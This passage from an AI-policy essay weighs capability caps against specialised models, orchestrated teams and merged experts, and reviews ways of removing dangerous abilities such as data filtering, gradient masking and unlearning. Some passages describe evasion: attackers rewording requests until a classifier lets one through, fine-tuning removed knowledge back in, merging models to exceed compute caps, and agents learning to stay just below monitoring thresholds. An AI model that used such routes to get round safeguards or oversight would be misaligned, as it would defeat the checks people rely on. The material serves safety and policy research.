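The provider of a general model can more easily keep its chips busy because it serves many customers who need them at different times. A specialist that costs a tenth as much as a general model at full load will cost the same per token if its chips are busy 5% of the time and the general model's are busy 50%. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* acknowledges that specialists are harder to keep fully used and that cost estimates often leave out the staff who run them. It says the "jury is still out" on whether these costs cancel the specialists' cost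 advantage, though better scheduling software should help.

### Why buyers may pay more for breadth

Economies of scope exist when one producer can make several products together for less than separate producers could. Ngo's point about shared faculties describes an economy of this kind in training. Buyers may have similar reasons to prefer one broad system, even if every specialist is a little better or cheaper at its own job.

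A general model may adapt faster than a specialised one when work changes. If an insurer starts selling a new kind of policy, it can explain the policy to a general model the same day, while a specialised model tuned on the old policies may need new data and new tests. Employers value adaptable people for the same reason, especially in senior jobs, although they also pay well for experts.

Separate tools also have to pass work to each other. An assistant that handles email, the calendar and travel bookings can take a moved meeting into account when it books the train. If three separate assistants do these jobs, the one booking the train gets the new meeting time only if someone has connected them properly. If a job passes through ten tools and each of the nine handovers succeeds 99% of the time, about 9% of jobs will go wrong at a handover. A general model avoids these failures, though it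 can still make other mistakes.

Buyers also have to negotiate contracts, check security and train staff for every tool they adopt. For a small firm, that effort could easily outweigh a saving of a few dollars per million tokens.

Specialised systems are more convenient in some ways. According to the Nvidia paper, a small model tuned to produce a single format is less likely to make formatting errors that break the software reading its output. It can also answer faster, which is useful in a telephone conversation.

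### Maintenance and obsolescence

Both kinds of system need upkeep. When tax rates change, the owner of a specialised system has to update it, or at least the documents it uses, and then test it again. A company with 30 specialised systems may have to do this for each one.

Users of general models instead have to adapt when their supplier replaces a model. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. Replacements can come within a year. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for the chat version of GPT-5.2, a model released in late 2025, and recommended GPT-5.5 in its place.

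Upgrading is harder for companies that have tuned a model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents for real users. The teams reported that tuning takes a lot of effort and that they may have to pay for retraining when a new version of the underlying model comes out. A company that owns a copy of the old version can keep using it, but misses the improvements its competitors get.

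A specialised system becomes obsolete when a general model does its job better or nearly as cheaply. This can happen very soon after launch, so how quickly the developer can recover its costs is crucial.

### A break-even calculation

The payback time in months is

T = F/(V × s)

where F is now the cost of building the specialist, V is the number of tokens it processes each month, in millions, and s is the saving per million tokens compared with a general model.

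As an illustration, suppose a specialist costs $2 million to build and saves $3.60 per million tokens, and a company uses 30 billion tokens a month. The specialist would save $108,000 a month and pay for itself in about 18.5 months.

If a new general model overtakes the specialist after six months, the company has saved $648,000 but lost about $1.35 million overall. If a cap stops general models from improving for three years, the company saves $3.89 million and gains about $1.89 million overall. This extra time to profit from a specialist is the strongest economic reason to expect a cap to favour specialists, although the cap does not make them any better or cheaper.

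Very large users would build specialised systems with or without a cap. A company that used 93 billion tokens a month would recover the $2 million in six months. Maintenance costs of $30,000 a month, however, would lengthen the payback period at the original volume to almost 26 months.

The company also has to believe that the cap will last. Suppose that general models either stay frozen for the full three years or overtake the specialist after six months. Ignoring maintenance, the investment is worthwhile on average only if the chance that they stay frozen is above about 42%. A company might be that confident in a permanent legal limit, but it might not be in Pachocki's limits, because he means them to be temporary.

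The specialist still saves $3.60 per million tokens if a new general model is better but no cheaper. If the specialist already sorts invoices well enough, its owner can ignore the new model. The danger of being overtaken is greatest in work where customers always want better answers, such as legal research or programming, so a cap would protect specialists most in those fields. A good specialist in those fields also usually has to start from a strong general model.

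### When the frozen model gets cheaper

General models could still get cheaper under a cap on capability. Competition might even push prices down faster, because companies that could not offer a more capable model would have to compete on other things, such as price.

Prices have fallen quickly for some fixed levels of ability. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on what teachers need to know. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, nearly matched the best score of April 2024 about a year later, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. This is only one test, and a small model that does well on it may be weaker elsewhere. But Qwen is a general model, so buyers did not need a specialised one to get the saving.

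The effect on the break-even is large. Better methods would also make the specialist cheaper to run. If both running costs fall at the same steady rate, the gap between them shrinks at that rate too. The table shows what the company in the example would save over three years on that assumption.

| Yearly fall in both running costs | Saved in three years | Result after paying the $2 million |
|---|---|---|
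| None | $3.89 million | $1.89 million gain |
| 25% | $2.60 million | $0.60 million gain |
| 50% | $1.64 million | $0.36 million loss |
| Two thirds | $1.14 million | $0.86 million loss |
| 90% | $0.56 million | $1.44 million loss |

The specialist stops being worthwhile once running costs fall by about 40% a year. At 50%, it would never pay for itself, because it would save only about $1.87 million even if it ran forever. The last two rows show costs falling threefold and tenfold each year, the range suggested earlier for gains in training efficiency. Running costs need not follow training costs exactly, but they would have to fall much more slowly for the specialist to be worthwhile on price alone.

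The company could still break even on the original schedule if its use doubled every year while the saving per token halved, because it would go on saving $108,000 a month. Such growth is quite possible, since people tend to use more of something as it gets cheaper. An organisation with a fixed amount of work, such as a hospital with a steady number of scans, could not count on it.

So a cap does little to protect specialists that compete mainly on cost. It better protects those that do a job more accurately, faster or more privately than a general model, because these advantages remain when the general model's price falls. A medical service that doctors prefer for its sources could keep its customers even if the general alternative were almost free.

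### What companies do now

Companies that build AI agents have mostly chosen general models. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom described systems in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of those teams, 14 used models without any extra training, and 17 relied on closed models from commercial developers. Two teams said explicitly that existing models met their needs.

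The teams generally considered the cost of running a model negligible next to the cost of the doctors, engineers and other experts whose work it supported. If an agent uses a million tokens to save an hour of work worth $100, a specialised model that saves another $3.60 hardly changes the decision.

Six teams trained their models further. Five used fine-tuning, two of them consistently and three only for large clients with enough data to justify the expense. Four of the five also used general models without fine-tuning. The sixth team used models trained with reinforcement learning for scientific discovery.

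The exceptions fit the cost analysis fairly well. One team tuned an open model to maintain computer infrastructure because the volume of work was too high for a commercial service and the company already owned the chips. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time also tuned their models.

In the survey, 59% of systems used more than one model, though only 22 people answered that question. Some teams route simple steps to a small model and difficult ones to a large model, which saves money. Others pair a chemistry model with a general one that does the reasoning, or add a model that turns text into speech. But some keep an old model running because its replacement broke their software, so a count of models overstates how much companies specialise.

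The sample is small and comes largely from the researchers' contacts, and most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. It also covers only agents built on language models, so it does not show how many companies use narrow systems for jobs such as fraud detection or weather forecasting.

Suppliers have also made tuning less attractive. OpenAI promoted it to developers in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) and, according to the software company Tessl, was still recommending it in 2025 as the "tailored option" for businesses. But in May 2026 OpenAI closed its tuning platform to new users. Existing active customers can train models until 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Their tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires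 the general models they are based on.

Tessl links the decision to general models that need less tuning, while the developer who started the forum thread suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. Both explanations are plausible. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on tuning had been wasted. Developers can avoid this risk by tuning an open model, as the radiology team did, but then they have to run it themselves or pay someone to host it.

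There is weaker evidence that companies are merging specialised product lines into general ones. In a *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down several older models in July 2026, including separate ones for web search, audio and operating a computer. It wanted to "simplify model selection" and recommended newer alternatives. But a company can replace an old search model with a new search model, so the notice does not show that general models took over these jobs.

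All this evidence comes from a market in which general models keep improving. A cap would remove some of the reasons companies give for avoiding specialisation. If new versions were no longer much more capable, companies would need to replace their tuned models less often, and suppliers would be under less pressure to retire the models those were built on. Teams whose general model was already good enough would still have no reason to change. The companies most likely to specialise are those with very large volumes of work, data they cannot share, or strict limits on response time.

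## How specialised systems combine into a general one

A cap could lead companies to build specialised systems and still fail to keep AI narrow, because customers can connect those systems together. They usually do this with an orchestrator, a component that splits a job into parts, assigns each to another model or tool and combines the results.

### One job from start to finish

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of a report on a company's finances. An investor asks for the report, and the work then goes through five steps:

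1. The orchestrator decides what the report needs and writes instructions for three other agents.
2. A search agent finds news about the company and its official filings.
3. A document reader extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. A programming agent runs code on the figures to find trends.
5. The orchestrator combines the results in a summary.

A careful developer would add a check before the last step. If the document reader gives revenue in thousands of dollars and the programming agent treats the figures as millions, the trend will look right but every amount will be wrong by a factor of 1,000. An orchestrator that detects the mismatch can send the work back.

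None of the agents could produce the report alone.

### The orchestrator has to be broad

The orchestrator needs broader capabilities than the specialists. It has to interpret whatever the user asks, work out what a good answer would contain, choose the right tools and detect when two results are inconsistent. *AgentOrch* (2026) points out that an orchestrator that plans the whole job in advance must also specify how to call each tool and how data will pass between them.

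The orchestrator needs much less depth because the specialists supply it. But checking their work may take expertise that the orchestrator lacks. It can test a program by running it, but if it knows little law, it cannot easily recognise a bad legal argument.

A cap could therefore keep the whole system narrow by ruling out every competent orchestrator, but the cap would probably have to be very low. In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to orchestrate five others with 4 to 9 billion each. On ten tests involving images, such as reading charts and counting objects, the combination averaged 70.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 69.3%. The combination averaged 52.7% when the orchestrator was untrained.

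The combination did worse than GPT-5 on three of the ten tests, and trailed it by 18 points on the one for advanced mathematics. The orchestrator's training examples also closely matched six of the tests, and some of the five models were small general models rather than narrow ones. Still, the result shows that a group of small models can roughly match a much stronger one across a fair range of tasks.

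Wu and colleagues then added two more models and four new skills without retraining the orchestrator. The larger system averaged 59.5% on four further tests, higher than all the closed commercial models in the comparison. A cap on training would not have prevented this expansion, provided the added models were legal, because it involved no new training.

*ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports a similar result for an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that calls other models and tools. The orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and cost less to run.

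Models of this size fit easily under the compute caps described earlier. Even training an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take only about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause.

However, an orchestrator can be too weak. *SciOrch* (2026) uses one with 8 billion parameters to coordinate 16 commercial models on scientific questions, because a version with 4 billion failed to divide the questions properly in early trials. Larger orchestrators also tend to do better. In *E³-Orch* (2026), increasing the orchestrator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the score on every reported test, for example from 15.2% to 20.5% on GAIA, a test of research skills.

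Capping the orchestrator would thus reduce the system's performance somewhat, but capping the specialists might reduce it more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed stronger and weaker models in teams that searched the web for answers. In all three model families, teams with a weaker orchestrator and stronger assistants beat teams with a stronger orchestrator and weaker assistants.

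So an orchestrator under a cap would probably be good enough for jobs that divide into a few clear parts. Most of these tests use fairly short problems, so they are weaker evidence about projects that take weeks.

### How errors accumulate

Long projects are harder because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A single general model faces the same problem, but without the added risk of failed handovers between systems.

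Checking each step helps a lot. The table assumes that attempts fail independently and that the checker never rejects correct work.

| How the system handles each step | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95% | 36% |
| A checker catches 80% of failures and orders one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 99.3% | 86% |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 99.9% | 98% |

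Enough checking makes very long jobs possible. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by treating each step as a separate subtask. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, a system must make fewer than about one error per 1.4 million steps. That rate is much more realistic for small steps with clear answers than for decisions such as whether to buy a company.

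Voting cannot remove mistakes that every attempt shares. If one step in 100 fails for a reason that affects all the attempts, voting cannot raise the success rate on a 20-step task above 82%. Specialists tuned from the same general model would probably share many mistakes.

### Where teams beat a single agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams similar computing budgets. In some teams the agents worked independently, while in others they debated, reported to an orchestrator or did both. The table shows each change relative to the single agent's score, so an improvement from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

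| Task | Average score of a single agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Working through a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

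Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study the news while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, each action depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object in three turns. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team used much of its budget on messages.

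Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and structures. The most reliable pattern was that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. The software and command-line results are less precise than the others because each combination attempted only 20 problems.

The 45% pattern suggests that a cap could make teams of agents more attractive. Without a cap, general models would keep improving and pass 45% on more and more tasks, so their users would have less reason to add agents. If a cap kept the models below 45% on a hard task, teams might keep their advantage for as long as the cap lasted.

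Other research has found less benefit from teams. A team makes many calls to its models, so comparing it with one answer from a single model is unfair. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies and found that teams averaged 4.2 percentage points below single models given several attempts or a matched budget. In one of these studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate answers 74.7%.

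Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion for questions that require several linked facts. With equal reasoning budgets, one agent did as well as a team or better. Tran and Kiela argue that a summary passed between agents can lose information but cannot add to what the first agent knew. A team should do better mainly when it spends more computation or when one agent struggles to use a very long text.

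In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic scored 1.5 points above a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with two to three times the computation, the team only tied with the single agent.

These comparisons may underestimate teams of real specialists. Kim and colleagues used general models with different instructions, so every agent knew much the same things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when the agents' separate evidence adds nothing to what they all share, messages between them cannot add information about the answer. But if three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and the question is whether the sum is odd, they can always answer correctly by pooling all three digits, while any two of them could only guess. Specialists trained on different data are closer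 to this case.

But having different information only helps if agents use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence on a multiple-choice test, their debates did worse than both random guessing and a control in which the messages belonged to a different question.

Under a cap, equal computing budgets may also be the wrong basis for comparison. A customer who cannot legally buy a stronger model may be willing to pay for a team that uses ten times as much computation, which a limit on training would not restrict. Even very inefficient teams could then be worth using, at least on jobs that divide well.

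### Merging separately trained experts

An orchestrator keeps its specialists as separate models, but developers can also merge several models into one, commonly as a mixture of experts. The merged model contains several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each token.

Merging is difficult if the experts have nothing in common. *FlexOlmo* (2025) found that experts trained separately from the same starting model still drifted too far apart to merge easily. It solved this by training each expert alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model, so that all the experts learned to work with that model and therefore with each other.

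*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) uses a similar method for models that also go through post-training. Developers can train the experts on different hardware and at different times, then merge them and train only the router. The merged model performed about as well in each field as that field's separate expert.

This creates a serious problem for a cap that counts each training run separately. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects that developers with a limited computing budget might spend half of it on a general model and the other half on a narrower range of tasks. Suppose that ten developers do this under his limit of 10^27 FLOP, all starting from the same general model. Each specialist has used exactly the permitted amount. If they merge the ten, the result draws on

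5 × 10^26 + 10 × (5 × 10^26) = 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP,

which is 5.5 times the limit. Aguirre's total limit would forbid the merged model, but a meter on the chips would record only ten legal runs and a small one for the router.

Merging mainly adds breadth. The merged model would be about as good at chemistry as the chemistry expert. It would probably be weaker than a single model trained with 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which could transfer what it learned between fields throughout training. Merging would therefore weaken a cap on breadth more than a cap on depth.

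Developers can also blend the parameters of several models without adding a router, and they sometimes have reason to do so even when no cap applies. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model blended from three experts, one of them for following instructions precisely. The developers trained the experts separately because training all the skills together had made the model worse at following instructions.

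Blending works less well for very narrow models. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), no blending proportions preserved every expert's full skills, because gains in one field reduced skill in another. Models each trained on a mixture of objectives were easier to combine. A cap that kept every specialist strictly narrow would make such merging harder, but derived specialists already have some of the breadth it requires.

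### General intelligence spread across a network

Merged models and orchestrated products usually have an owner whom a regulator can inspect. Tomašev and colleagues consider a system with no single owner. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but pass tasks to whichever agent does them best. The hypothesis builds on Drexler's model of AI services.

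Their main reason is economic. The most advanced model costs too much for most tasks, so they expect businesses to use many cheaper, specialised agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easier to connect these agents and tools. The network could improve gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could buy skills from one another, and people could do the narrow tasks that no agent could do.

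Such a network would be hard to recognise because nobody would announce its release. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether it routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, and whether those problems span enough fields for the network to count as general. The financial report example meets the first condition but doesn't cover enough fields.

The experiments with teams make it doubtful that a network would become general just by growing. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rose much faster than the number of agents. By their formula, doubling a team from four agents to eight would roughly triple the number of turns. Under a fixed budget, each agent had too little left for its own reasoning once a team grew beyond three or four. But they tested no more than nine agents, and a large market would not have a fixed budget.

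The hypothesis also depends on single models remaining weak in important areas. General models have improved since Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, and without a cap, one of them might become fully general before any network did. A cap would limit single models but not networks, so it would make patchwork AGI more likely to come first.

They propose four layers of protection for the network:

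- Agents would trade in a controlled market with monitored links to the outside world. Each would have a digital identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous.
- Every agent would have to meet safety standards before joining. For example, people would need a reliable way to stop it, along with any work it had delegated to others.
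- Independent overseers would study which agents work together and look for stable groups whose abilities suddenly increase.
- Governments would set rules on liability, insurance and the concentration of computing power. The law might hold a group of agents responsible in the way that it holds a company responsible for its employees' work.

The market rules include a kind of capability cap for groups of agents. If a group took too much computing power, created new agents too quickly or suddenly did much better on tests, the market could isolate it and limit its resources. Barriers inside the market could also stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one with access to data. Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so the overseers would keep some thresholds secret.

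Tomašev and colleagues argue that messages between agents may be easier to regulate than the internal workings of one large model. This seems plausible, but only if the agents stay inside the market. Every link that makes the market useful also gives the agents a way to affect the outside world, and human reviewers could not keep up with the volume of transactions. Many of the proposed measures also need more development before they can be used.

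### What a cap would have to count

For AI to remain specialised as a whole, a cap would have to apply to more than individual models.

| What the cap counts | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Each training run | Merged models, orchestrated systems and networks |
| All the training behind each model | Orchestrated systems and networks |
| Each system as sold, with its tools | Combinations that customers assemble themselves |
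| Groups of agents that work together | Groups that avoid monitoring |

Applying the cap to whole systems seems the most practical improvement. A regulator could test an orchestrator together with everything it can call, and refuse approval if the combination exceeded the limit. The company would have to report new tools, since adding a specialist can make the system more capable without any training. The regulator would also have to decide whether products from two companies become one system when a customer connects them.

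A limit on running speed has an advantage here because the operations of all the components can be added together. But Aguirre's speed limit is too high to make much difference to small models.

Counting at the level of networks would require regulators to see how agents from many companies interact, which would be expensive and intrusive. Restricting orchestrators instead would require a government to ban or closely control even modest general systems, because an ordinary general assistant can do that job and small models that could do it are already available to download. The main proposals for caps would leave these systems legal.

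Aguirre would not go that far, since he would allow the combined system to be general. He accepts that a system made of understandable parts may take more engineering than one large model, and he sees this as a reason for compute limits, which would make the modular approach more practical by comparison. He also wants the parts to communicate in ways that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. Regulators would therefore have to inspect how people control the whole system as well as how large its parts are.

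## Removing chosen capabilities from a general model

A government worried about a few dangerous abilities could let developers build a general model and require them to remove those abilities, instead of limiting everything the model can do. The model would stay broad, so this would do little to make AI systems specialised. But it might provide some of the safety that supporters of caps want without making the model worse at law or programming.

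Developers can try to remove an ability before, during or after training. They can also leave it in the model and try to stop people from using it. These approaches differ most in how hard it is for someone to get the ability back.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep the subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two of them, a small classifier could estimate whether it was hazardous. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

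The stricter of the two filters did not use the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, a little over 8% of the pretraining documents. The other used the classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and gene editing. Many of these questions are easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The researchers dropped the guessable ones, and in a second test they had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

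The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood all 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred. But the attack was small, using about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a short attack can easily run a longer one. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the hazard-related dataset and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

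Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text, and it can miss a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. A small model estimated whether each token was medical. It used the text before and after the token, because a word like "virus" can refer to disease or computer security. In one version, the main model could read the flagged tokens but did not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaced them.

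Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Under the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. Token filtering therefore works like a very tight compute cap on one subject, and its effect increased with model size.

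The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their written answers to common health questions scored 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in biology fell slightly, and scores in other subjects hardly changed.

Filtering depends heavily on the accuracy of the classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of the tokens, the filter became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

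The models that had seen blank markers could still learn which questions to refuse, although some researchers had worried that a model with no knowledge of a subject would not recognise them. After some training in refusal, these models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they still answered ordinary ones. Models trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

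Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would explain why their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects could not easily train the model to refuse questions about only one.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

A filter does not remove hazardous text that its classifier misses. Developers could instead train the model to store what it learns about a dangerous subject in a known group of parameters, then delete that group after training. They have to plan for this from the start, because skills normally spread across a network, as Michaud and colleagues found when they tried to remove individual ones.

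During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would alter the model's error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these gradients depending on the text being processed. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they directed the learning from 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", into a reserved group of neurons, then deleted those neurons.

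The deletion damaged the whole model, so the researchers repaired it with a little more training on ordinary text. They also tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples. The model's loss on virology text remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 words out of the test made little difference, so the reserved neurons had apparently picked up related knowledge too. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it is useful because a developer will probably never label all the dangerous text.

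Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that had learned from English Wikipedia. Their version, selective gradient masking, treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved parameters.
- Text confidently labelled as something else goes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
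- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. These made up one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method's main drawback was that it needed about 5% or 6% more training compute to reach the same general performance.

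The method also worked well when some labels were missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

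The share of knowledge that leaked in this way fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but commercial models are vastly larger, and the trend may not continue that far. The study also measured only loss and did not test what the models could do.

### Unlearning, and distilling the result

A company that has already trained its model can try machine unlearning, since filtering and gradient masking are of little use by then. Unlearning alters the finished model using examples of what it should forget and what it should keep. One common method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted material. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes that material.

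Unlearning takes little compute, but it mostly hides an ability instead of removing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with two models of 100 million parameters each, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Its parameters had evidently kept a lot of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

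A model that started from random parameters and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Asking a model questions is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has lost an ability. A better test is to try to train the ability back in and measure how much data this takes.

Rathi and Radford ran tests of this kind, as did Shilov and colleagues. The table shows how much text on the removed subject it took to restore a model to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with the amount needed after RMU.

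| Subject and model size | Method | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Filtering whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Not learning to predict medical tokens | 3 times |
| Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Replacing medical tokens with blank markers | 13 times |
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Filtering biology articles | 6.5 times |
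| Biology, 254 million parameters | Filtering biology and related subjects | 7 times |
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Selective gradient masking | 7 times |

In the biology tests, restoring the ability took 92 million tokens of biology after gradient masking, compared with 13 million after RMU. The 92 million tokens equal about two thirds of all the biology in the original training data, so an attacker would have to teach the gradient-masked model much of the subject again.

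Harmless training can undo some of these methods too. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while their filtered models were unaffected. This is a problem for any company that lets customers fine-tune its models.

Lee and colleagues found that distillation makes unlearning last much longer. A developer first applies unlearning and then trains a new model to imitate the result. The new model picks up the abilities that the teacher still shows, but not the ones that remain hidden in its parameters. However, training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They set the parameters to

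(1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

where β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the developer is starting again with a random model. Higher values of α made the removal last longer but also made the repair more expensive.

At its strongest setting, this method made small models as resistant to relearning as models trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the data.

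The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made weapons-related knowledge harder to restore, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they gave the model too little text to recover, since they used only 0.015% as much as Google did in pretraining. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could apply unlearning first at little extra cost.

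### Restricted access and absent capability

Most of the limits that users notice leave the model able to do the forbidden task. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, run classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, or instruct the model to keep to one role, as Lei and colleagues did.

These restrictions tend to fail against persistent users. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found easy ways around even the classifiers that protect leading models. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries 100 different wordings. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A company can make this harder by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests.

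A stricter classifier wrongly blocks more harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will turn away about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives.

Restrictions have the advantage that developers can adjust them after release or lift them for people they trust. A vaccine laboratory could have full access to a model that refuses the same questions from the public. But this works only because the model can still answer those questions. Anyone who stole its parameters, or downloaded them if the developer had published them, could run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals.

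When a model lacks a capability, an attacker has to supply the missing training. Absence is a matter of degree, though, because someone with enough data and compute could teach the model almost anything. A law requiring developers to remove an ability would therefore need to specify how much retraining the removal must withstand. If the law only prohibited models from helping people make weapons, a developer could comply by training a model to refuse, without removing the ability.

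Developers can also combine the two approaches. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The company could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing material, which would cost far less than training a second model from scratch. Selective gradient masking produces both versions from a single training run, since the developer can keep one copy with the reserved parameters and one without.

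In either case, the public version would really lack the ability, and stealing it would not help a thief much. But the complete version would still exist, and the company would have to protect it. Strict bans on dangerous abilities, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, might forbid the company from building the complete version at all.

### Overlapping knowledge and outside help

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model might therefore learn enough from general sources even if its developer removed everything specifically about weapons. Removing the general sources too could make the model useless to biologists.

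Existing filters remove a lot of useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Better classifiers would flag fewer harmless documents, but they could not separate the good and bad uses of a single fact. A paper on how a virus enters human cells may help both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

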